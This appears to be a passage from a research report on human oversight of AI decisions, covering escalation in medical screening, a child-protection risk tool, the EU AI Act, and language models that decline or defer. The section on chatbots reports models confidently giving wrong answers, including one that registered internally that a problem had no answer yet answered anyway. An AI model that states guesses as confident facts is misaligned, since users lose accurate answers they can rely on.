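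In the third experiment, participants had to press a button to see a second opinion, and only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever did. Those who used the button were not clearly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong. In the first group, they requested a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the second, they did so on 43% and 37%. Both differences could be due to chance. The button did not significantly change overall accuracy. The 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI followed the AI on 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the button.

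However, nobody available to escalate to was more accurate than the AI. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues publish imply that the better set of workers was right on about 72% of the reviews, the worse set on about 42%, and the AI on 75%. Someone who never pressed the button may therefore have lost little. Participants also spent only five to eight seconds on each review, so their habits may be a poor guide to how a nurse with a patient in front of her would act.

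No study seems to have tested giving users an "I don't know" option alongside AI advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' personal finance experiment, the AI could withhold advice, but participants always had to choose.

Another approach is to escalate a case whenever the person and the AI disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Nobody has to know what they are bad at, because the procedure escalates disagreements automatically.

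The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 past decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 points on average. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Its advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person wrong. People who saw the AI's advice in that situation switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

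The same feature makes the procedure weaker in a failure region. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, because people and AI tended to make the same mistakes. By these figures, the procedure is more accurate overall only where the AI is right more than 53% of the time. Where the AI is right 55% of the time, the gain would be less than half a point.

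The result changes considerably when the case goes to a more accurate tie-breaker, which is escalation in the full sense. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues found that the procedure beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person came from the most accurate third. The gain was largest when the first person was one of the least accurate.

In the 1,000-case example, the user and the AI disagree on 99 of the 200 cases in the failure region if their errors are independent. Escalating only those 99 saves 1,485, about three quarters of what escalating all 200 saves, and takes half the specialist's time. Outside the region, they disagree on 148 of the 800 cases. The AI is right on 77% of those, so escalating them roughly breaks even. Under the disagreement rule, the user doesn't have to judge her own ability, but she still benefits from knowing where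 the failure region is.

### Why staff keep cases they should pass on

A user may know that someone else should handle a case and still not escalate it. The evidence on this comes mainly from hospital wards without AI. Many hospitals calculate an early warning score from a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, and staff are supposed to call for help when it passes a set level. Nurses need little self-knowledge to decide which patients to escalate, because they can go by the score.

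Hospital staff often delay calling an emergency team even when a patient meets the criteria for one. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review, reports late calls for 21% to 57% of these patients. Nurses hesitated to bypass ward doctors or bother the team, and some thought the ward had the situation under control. The review also cites earlier research that attributes delays to heavy workloads and overconfidence.

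Fear of blame is a recurring barrier to escalation. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* (Archer, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that inexperience and fear of criticism delayed action, while supportive teams made it easier. Inexperienced nurses probably have the most to gain from a second opinion, so those who most need to escalate may be the slowest to do it. People can also be blamed after they escalate. According to *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, assistant nurses in a Singapore hospital wanted a written record that they had told the nurse in charge about a patient's decline, so that nobody could accuse them of staying silent. The same review also lists unclear policies and gaps in training as barriers.

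Staff may also doubt the warning itself. For *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) spent 55 hours observing wards at two British hospital sites, where nurses said the warning scores failed in some clinical situations. Nurses can notice trouble that a score misses, such as a change in a patient's skin colour or personality. But *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*, a review of 24 interview and observation studies, reports that escalation went best when nurses had numbers to show and was harder when they were worried about a patient whose score was still normal.

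This suggests that descriptions of failure regions could make it easier for nurses to escalate, a benefit that experiments on accuracy would not detect. "The classifier gets 45% of dark photographs wrong" is an easier message to send an ophthalmologist than "I'm not sure about this one." If the classifier reports 80% confidence on the same photograph, escalating could become harder, because the nurse would have to justify doubting the classifier. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

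Targets for speed or case numbers may well discourage escalation too, though published evidence on this seems scarce. And sometimes a user decides to escalate but nobody is available, as happened to the San Francisco dispatcher stuck on hold with Waymo.

Some child protection offices have a standing rule that requires a supervisor's approval. The wards had a rule too, but it relied on a nurse phoning someone. If a clinic's software sends every dark photograph to the ophthalmologist unless someone stops it, the case is escalated even when the nurse is too busy or nervous to act, and the nurse doesn't have to admit doubt or interrupt anyone.

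## Escalation in medical screening and child protection

Breast screening programmes in much of Europe have long had a standing rule for escalation. Two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and if they disagree, the case goes to a third reader or a small panel. Eye clinics and child protection hotlines also use AI, but a doubtful case there may result in a referral, go to a supervisor or not be passed to anyone.

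### Breast screening with two readers

Screening programmes call a further opinion "arbitration", or "consensus" if readers reach it in a discussion. They differ in which cases get a further opinion. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes two centres. At the first, arbitrators saw only the cases on which the readers disagreed. At the second, they also reviewed every woman whom both readers wanted to recall for more tests. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, two radiologists discuss every examination that either reader has flagged, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

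If an AI replaces one of the two readers, its doubtful answers can already be escalated, because the remaining reader can trigger arbitration by disagreeing with it. At the two centres, this replacement halved the number of human readings for the cases the AI read. The AI excluded 8.7% of cases, which would still need two human readers, so the overall saving was 46%. Abstention does little harm in this workflow, since the case goes back to the ordinary procedure.

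But some of the work moves to the arbitrators. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre, from 891 to 2,158, and by 22% at the second, from 2,558 to 3,125.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in the British National Health Service, calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two readers in past screening. Ordinary readings would have fallen from 249,916 to 133,943, and arbitrations would have risen from 7,740 to 12,408. If each arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reader time would have fallen by 32.1%. By these figures, an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as an ordinary reading to cancel the saving. However, some services let radiographers, who are not doctors, read mammograms but not arbitrate, so a programme that is short of arbitrators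 could end up with a longer queue even though the total work has fallen.

Detection rose from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women at sites that arbitrate every recall. The new arrangement missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk.

Without arbitration, women are recalled whenever the AI raises a false alarm. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into screening, found that the effect of replacing a reader with an AI ranged from a modest fall in recalls to a 90% rise. The outliers were studies in which every woman flagged by either the person or the AI was recalled.

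A programme can also keep both human readers and add the AI as a third. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. Any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the system escalates the case, this works even when both radiologists are confident and wrong. Adding the AI detected cancer better than ordinary double reading, but two radiologists still had to read every examination.

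### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden, used an AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The software scored every examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, but it never decided a case alone. The comparison group got standard double reading.

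The trial assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that result. The detection and workload figures below are from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

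| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The researchers wanted to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly meets the aim but doesn't show whether AI-supported reading prevents any interval cancers. The higher detection rate doesn't show this either, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive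 subtypes (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

A workload reduction of 44.2% implies that roughly 12 examinations in 100 got a second reading. Under the rule, those readings go to examinations where the AI suspects cancer, rather than those where it is likely to be wrong. If the AI scores a cancer 9 or less, that case loses the second reader it would otherwise have had.

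In Norwegian screening records, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that ordinary screening had found, so about one in eight would have had only one reader. A newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which ordinary screening had missed. MASAI's results suggest that in Sweden the extra cancers found at least made up for any missed by a single reader.

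That is an average over all women, so it could hide a failure region. If researchers found a group in which the software scores cancers too low, the programme could give everyone in it two readers, whatever the score. If that group were 5% of women, readings would rise from about 112 to at most 117 per 100 women, compared with 200 under double reading for everyone.

Such a rule must use information available before the diagnosis. Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI support detected a larger share of cancers across ages and breast densities, but not a larger share of in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. A programme could base a rule on age or density, but not on in-situ cancer, because nobody knows that a woman has it until after the tests.

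### One reader, or none

In South Korea's national programme, and usually in the United States, one radiologist reads each mammogram. A radiologist who doubts the AI can ignore its mark or recall the woman, who then has to undergo an extra check. AI still seems to help. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study included in the review of ten years of research, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. But a radiologist given a description of a failure region would still have only the same two choices, unless the clinic also arranged a second reading for those cases.

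CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, lets the AI decide some cases with no human reader. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It uses the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases to estimate at which scores the AI is more reliable than the clinicians. For a new case, it accepts the AI's answer if the score is one of these and otherwise defers to the clinicians. It doesn't need the images or access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to a product it has bought.

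On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later used a similar approach to grade liver scarring on CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, and combining them reduced the need for a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

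Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on answers that clinicians had given without it, but radiologists may read mammograms differently once they know that the AI has already handled the easy ones.

CoDoC also uses only the score, so it can't detect a failure region where the AI is confident. Estimating reliability separately inside the region would correct this, but it takes a lot of data. At the detection rates above, a group of 1,000 women would have only about six cancers, too few to show whether the AI or the radiologists find more.

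### Diabetic eye screening

At first, patients in the Thai clinics had to travel to a specialist whenever Google's classifier rejected their photograph. In the later trial within the national programme, the classifier rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026).

Several nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors undervalued or dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. They wanted to show doctors the classifier's results to support their own. When the system abstained by rejecting a photograph, the nurses had no result to show, and they were overruled even if they could see that the eye was healthy. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that the field team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. This would have let nurses override the system,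 whereas the original workflow only provided for a referral.

Newer evidence shows that the share of ungradable images depends heavily on the setting.

| Setting | Share the AI could not grade | What happened to those cases |
|---|---|---|
| US trial of IDx-DR with 900 patients, using eye drops where needed | 3.9% of patients | Excluded from the accuracy figures |
| Seven clinics linked to Stanford University, without eye drops | 36.5% of visits | Referral, with specialists also reading the photographs |
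| Ten Danish general practices, without eye drops | None | The AI graded everything, including images that experts called ungradable |

IDx-DR works autonomously, giving a result without a doctor reading the photographs. Dow, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, followed 1,222 visits at the Stanford clinics. The system needs four photographs and rejects all of them if one is too poor. Staff could try up to four more times, and every patient whose photographs the system still rejected got a referral for an in-person examination.

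Most of those referrals were avoidable. A retina specialist could read the photographs from 88.1% of the visits that the AI had rejected, which raised the share of patients with a result from 63.5% to 95.6%. A panel of specialists was stricter and accepted 77.7%, which would raise the share to about 92%. When neither the AI nor the specialist could read a patient's photographs, doctors who examined the patients in person could assess 35 of 36 eyes and found disease in three.

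The clinics also had cheaper options than involving a specialist. Better training for the staff who take the photographs raised the share that could be graded to over 70% in the second year. Eye drops that widen the pupil would probably raise it further, though some clinics lack the staff or permission to use them. If a system is known to fail on dark photographs, the first thing to try is taking a better photograph.

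Dow and colleagues also tried escalating the AI's positive results. The published rates imply that the AI flagged 44 of the 80 patients whom a specialist later examined in person, and that 21 of those 44 had disease. An experienced specialist who reviewed the photographs of the 44 would have removed 22 of the 23 false positives and kept all 21 true positives. Results elsewhere may be worse, because specialists who read photographs from this programme without the AI found only 69.5% of the disease, and the patients who came for an examination were not a random sample.

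Review by a specialist also delays the result, and that delay may do more harm than the false alarms do. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* compared how many patients whose result called for referral went on to attend the university's eye institute. The rate was 35.5% (99 of 279) when the AI alone gave the result, but 11.7% (12 of 103) when a specialist reviewed the AI's result first, about the same as when specialists did all the reading. This is probably because the AI gives its result sooner.

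Suppose the AI flags 100 patients, 48 of whom have the disease, that both studies' figures apply to them, and that sick and healthy patients attend at the same rate. Immediate referral then brings about 17 patients with the disease and 18 healthy ones to the institute, while specialist review brings only about six with the disease and almost no healthy ones. The patients were not randomly assigned to these workflows, and some may have gone to other eye doctors, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, the more accurate workflow, specialist review, may be worse for patients. A specialist who reviewed the photographs while the patient was still at the clinic could avoid both problems, but would have to be on call.

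Automatic referral is still the default in at least some current programmes. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Johns Hopkins Medicine refers patients both when the screening result is positive and when the screening fails to produce a result.

The Danish clinics had the opposite problem. Their software could return a grey result for a poor image but never did, although experts judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software found disease in 14 of 19 affected eyes. It missed the other five, including two of the four whose photographs were ungradable. These numbers are very small, but failing to abstain is dangerous in this workflow because a "no disease" result ends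 the case.

Patients whom the AI clears also miss an ophthalmologist's check for other conditions. Ophthalmologists noted other findings in 96 of the 183 patients, including signs of glaucoma and cataracts, which the software doesn't look for.

In England's eye screening programme, unlike in these clinics, up to three human graders assess the photographs in turn, each more senior than the last. In British studies of AI as the first grader, a person reviewed every positive result and a random sample of the negative ones (10% in one evaluation). How much work this saves depends on the product. According to calculations in Retinal Physician, the best of eight systems would remove 77% of the 2.2 million people screened in a year from the graders' queue, and the worst would remove 26%.

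If the AI wrongly clears a certain kind of patient, graders can discover this failure region only through the random sample, because they see no other patients the AI clears. With the best system, checking 10% of the negatives would take about 170,000 human gradings a year, enough to compare its errors across cameras, clinics and age groups. If graders found a group on which the system did badly, they could go back to grading everyone in it themselves.

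### A risk score at a child protection hotline

Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls from people worried about a child. For each report, they decide whether to screen it in, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through an intrusive and unnecessary investigation.

In 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses records the county already holds, such as earlier child welfare cases and time in the county jail, to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The worker sees the estimate as a score from 1 to 20, alongside the caller's report and the family's file.

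Workers do not have to follow the score. When it is very high, however, the software marks the report as a mandatory screen-in, and a worker who wants to screen it out needs a supervisor's approval. This makes it harder to drop a high-scoring report than to investigate a low-scoring one. The rule therefore requires escalation in the cases where the worker's judgment differs most from the score.

For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

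The hospital clinicians in the experiment on withheld predictions did worse when most of the scores they saw were wrong. The hotline workers may have been harder to mislead because they had just heard the caller's account, which the tool does not use, and could check the same files that the tool had processed incorrectly. A wrong score is easier to doubt when it contradicts a file the worker can read than when it is about a blurred photograph.

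Unlike most experiments on overriding AI, this study covered real decisions with real consequences. One limit is that the fault did not affect reports at random. Another is that departing from a wrong score is not the same as making the right decision, and it is hard to check whether a decision was right. The tool predicts removal from home, and the authorities seldom remove a child from a family they never investigate, so the records contain little information about the reports that workers wrongly screened out.

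Two later studies looked at what guides workers when they depart from a score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the screen-in rates for Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they allowed for what the tool leaves out. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that organisational pressure also affected how far workers relied on the score, so they may not use a formal power to override it.

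The tool may be less reliable for families with few records in its data. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that it has far more information about poor families, because they use public services that keep records. The tool has little data on a family that pays for private treatment or has just moved to the county, so a low score may reflect missing records. If the county measured how often the tool fails for such families and told its workers, they could give the caller's account more weight. The county could also send low-scoring reports about these families to a supervisor, as it already does when a worker wants to drop a high-scoring report.

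A supervisor has more authority and usually more experience than the worker, but both rely on the same phone call and the same files. An investigator can get better evidence by visiting the home, much as an ophthalmologist can by examining the eye, but in child protection a wrongly flagged family should be spared that visit. A supervisor may add more by asking the worker to call a teacher or a doctor before any visit than by only giving a second opinion on the score.

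### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
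- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The fourth point guarantees what this report calls the override. The stop button halts the whole system, so it is useful when a broken lamp darkens every photograph, but not when one case among many good ones is doubtful.

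Other articles come close to requiring knowledge of failure regions. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to state its expected accuracy, any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

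None of this generally guarantees that a better-qualified second person is available. A clinic could train its nurse, tell her that the classifier misgrades 45% of dark photographs and let her disregard any grade, yet still have no ophthalmologist for her to ask. Knowing that the classifier is unreliable on dark photographs would then save nothing, as in the 1,000-case example with override alone. Arguably, a nurse who can't read dark photographs lacks the "necessary competence" to oversee the classifier on them. The Act does not state this explicitly, and a court might read it as requiring only general competence.

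The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows some exemptions for policing and border control. Even this rule does not require the second person to be more expert than the first, so it resembles double reading without arbitration.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The products include many medical devices, and the listed uses include recruitment and access to public benefits. The list does not name child protection hotlines,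 so it is uncertain whether a European version of the Allegheny tool would fall under Article 14.

### The workflows compared

The last column gives the most useful thing that each workflow could do with a description of a failure region.

| Workflow | Actions available | Who takes a doubtful case | Main cost | Use of a known failure region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, AI as one of two readers | Abstention, override, escalation by rule | Arbitrator or panel; two human readers if the AI abstains | 22% to 142% more arbitrations at two centres | Use two human readers for the whole region |
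| Breast screening as in MASAI | Override, escalation by AI score | Second radiologist | A cancer with a low score gets one reader | Add a second reader in the region, whatever the score |
| Breast screening with one reader | Accept, override | The same radiologist, or the recall clinic | Unnecessary recalls | Little, unless the clinic adds a second reading |
| CoDoC (tested on past cases) | Deferral by AI score | The usual clinical readers | Confident errors reach nobody | Estimate reliability separately in the region |
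| Autonomous eye screening with automatic referral | Abstention, then escalation | Ophthalmologist, in person | Travel, missed work, long waits | Retake the photograph, with eye drops if possible, before referring |
| Eye screening with specialist review | Abstention, escalation | Remote specialist, then ophthalmologist | Slower results, and perhaps fewer patients who attend | Send the region for review while the patient waits |
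| Allegheny hotline | Override, with a supervisor's approval at high scores | Supervisor | Supervisors' time, and pressure on workers to comply | Require a supervisor's review of low scores based on thin files |
| A workflow with only what Article 14 requires | Accept, override, stop | The same person | Errors where that person is also weak | None, unless the person is better than the AI there |

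## Chatbots and software agents that decline or ask for help

When a classifier rejects a photograph, the result is clearly missing, and a nurse or a referral rule can take over. Chatbots often invent an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

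### Why language models guess

Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. A model can learn the patterns of spelling from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a model at this stage produces errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

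Later training could teach the model to decline instead, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40. If it guesses, it averages 68 points and gives 32 wrong answers without a penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

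Now suppose each wrong answer loses three points. The model that declines still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 68 − 3 × 32 = −28. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns an average of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 75%. With a penalty of L points, Chow's rule applied to exam scoring gives a threshold of L / (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

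The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. The researchers compare two small models on a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, made far fewer errors because it often declined, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

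### How developers get a model to decline

A developer can tell a model when to decline, reward it during training for declining, compare several of its answers to the same question, or have a separate checker judge the answer.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the first and third methods on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. To compare answers, they had a model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers were consistent, and decline if they weren't. Without this check, GPT-5 was right on 49% of questions and, by the published scores, wrong on about 44%. With it, GPT-5 was right on 42% and wrong on about 14%. The check removed roughly four wrong answers for every right one it lost, but GPT-5's score would fall by seven points on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

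The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | No help | Told the scoring | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a sentence about the scoring helped about as much as the check, which runs the model three times per question instead of once. But the models did not adjust enough when the penalty for errors rose. With scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rules. They would have scored higher by always answering "I don't know".

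The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a technique that prevents many errors. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected such techniques for that reason. A consistency check also misses any error that the model repeats, and the Qwen models often repeated their errors on the medical exam questions described earlier.

Training that rewards only right answers can make models less likely to decline, because a model that is unsure can then earn a reward only by guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions that a model should not answer outright. Some had no known answer, some left out necessary details, and some rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics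 and science, the subjects that this training covers.

Models that answer when they should decline may still have the information they need to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but failed to decline it. Anthropic reported something similar for its later model Claude Opus 5, which in a "surprising number of cases" confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If models do have this information, better training could make them decline more often without teaching them anything new about the subject.

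### Current models on a test that penalises wrong answers

*AbstentionBench* tests whether a model detects faulty questions. A model also needs to decline valid questions that it can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't change it. In November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

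Scores have risen a great deal since 2025. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The revision lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy, so the comparison with 2025 understates the improvement.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of questions and decline or only partly answer about 10%. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that the model gives a wrong answer in 11% of the cases where it doesn't give a right one. Combined with its net score, this implies that it is right on about 58.5% of questions and wrong on about 4.5%. The table applies three penalties to these estimates.

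| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 58.5% |
| Wrong | 22% | 4.5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 58.5 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but hardly for someone asking about a drug dose. (These estimates assume that both models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty.)

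A low hallucination rate is not enough to recommend a model either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the three best.

A new model can also differ from its predecessor mainly in how readily it answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so its accuracy is higher but its net score is slightly lower.

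### From a small model to a larger one to a person

Declining is more useful when another model or a person can answer the question instead. In a cascade, a cheap model answers the questions it seems able to handle and passes the rest to a more expensive model, which can pass doubtful cases to a person.

*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested deferral to a person on 500 of the hardest questions in a standard mathematics benchmark. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer and tend to write more when a question is difficult, so the researchers sent the questions with the longest working to a person. With Qwen3 235B, handing over 7.5% of questions cut the error rate on the rest from about 3% to less than 1%. DeepSeek R1 gained about two percentage points in accuracy at the same rate of deferral. OpenAI's o3 gained nothing, because the length of its working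 did not predict its errors well.

By these figures, Qwen3 would hand over 75 of every 1,000 questions, and it would have got at least about 19 of those wrong. The handover reduces errors only if the person gets less than about a quarter of them wrong. Zellinger and Thomson assume that the person is always right and answers instantly. On problems this hard, most people would do worse than the model, so the questions need to go to a mathematician.

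The researchers then added a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, that received each question before the reasoning model did. It estimated the probability that its own answer was right. If the estimate was high, it gave the answer. If the estimate was lower, it passed the question to the reasoning model, and if it was very low, it sent the question straight to the person. The lower half of the table shows the results when the faster model handled 60% of questions without the reasoning model.

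| | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, reasoning model alone | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Time per question, alone | 126 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Cost per 1,000 questions, alone | $9.50 | $79 |
| Change in time with Llama in front | −38% | −37% |
| Change in cost with Llama in front | −12% | −46% |
| Accuracy on questions the AI answered | From 99% to 93% | From 96% to 91% |

(The accuracy figures are averages over systems that send between 0% and 20% of questions to a person.)

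The time saved is considerable, though less than expected. If Llama takes 12.4 seconds on every question and R1 takes its usual 90 seconds on 40% of them, the average should be about 48 seconds. The actual average was about 57, because R1 received the harder questions, which took it longer than usual. Zellinger and Thomson call this "latency drag".

In most uses, the cascade saves too little money to justify the errors it adds. With Qwen3, it saves about $1.10 per 1,000 questions and adds around 50 wrong answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs about two cents or less. With R1, that limit is about 80 cents. Qwen3 alone is cheaper and more accurate than the R1 cascade, so choosing a better model would save more than adding a second one. The person is likely to cost far more than either model. At $5 a question, handing over 75 questions costs $375.

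The models in this test are old, and prices and error rates have changed since. Given the relative cost of people and models, it is probably still better to try the best available model before involving a person, at least when nobody is waiting for a fast reply.

A cascade also depends on how well the first model's confidence predicts whether its answer is correct. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tested much smaller models, with one billion and eight billion parameters. The paper measured confidence by asking a model whether an answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". It then calculated how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of computation, compared with simply switching to the larger model.

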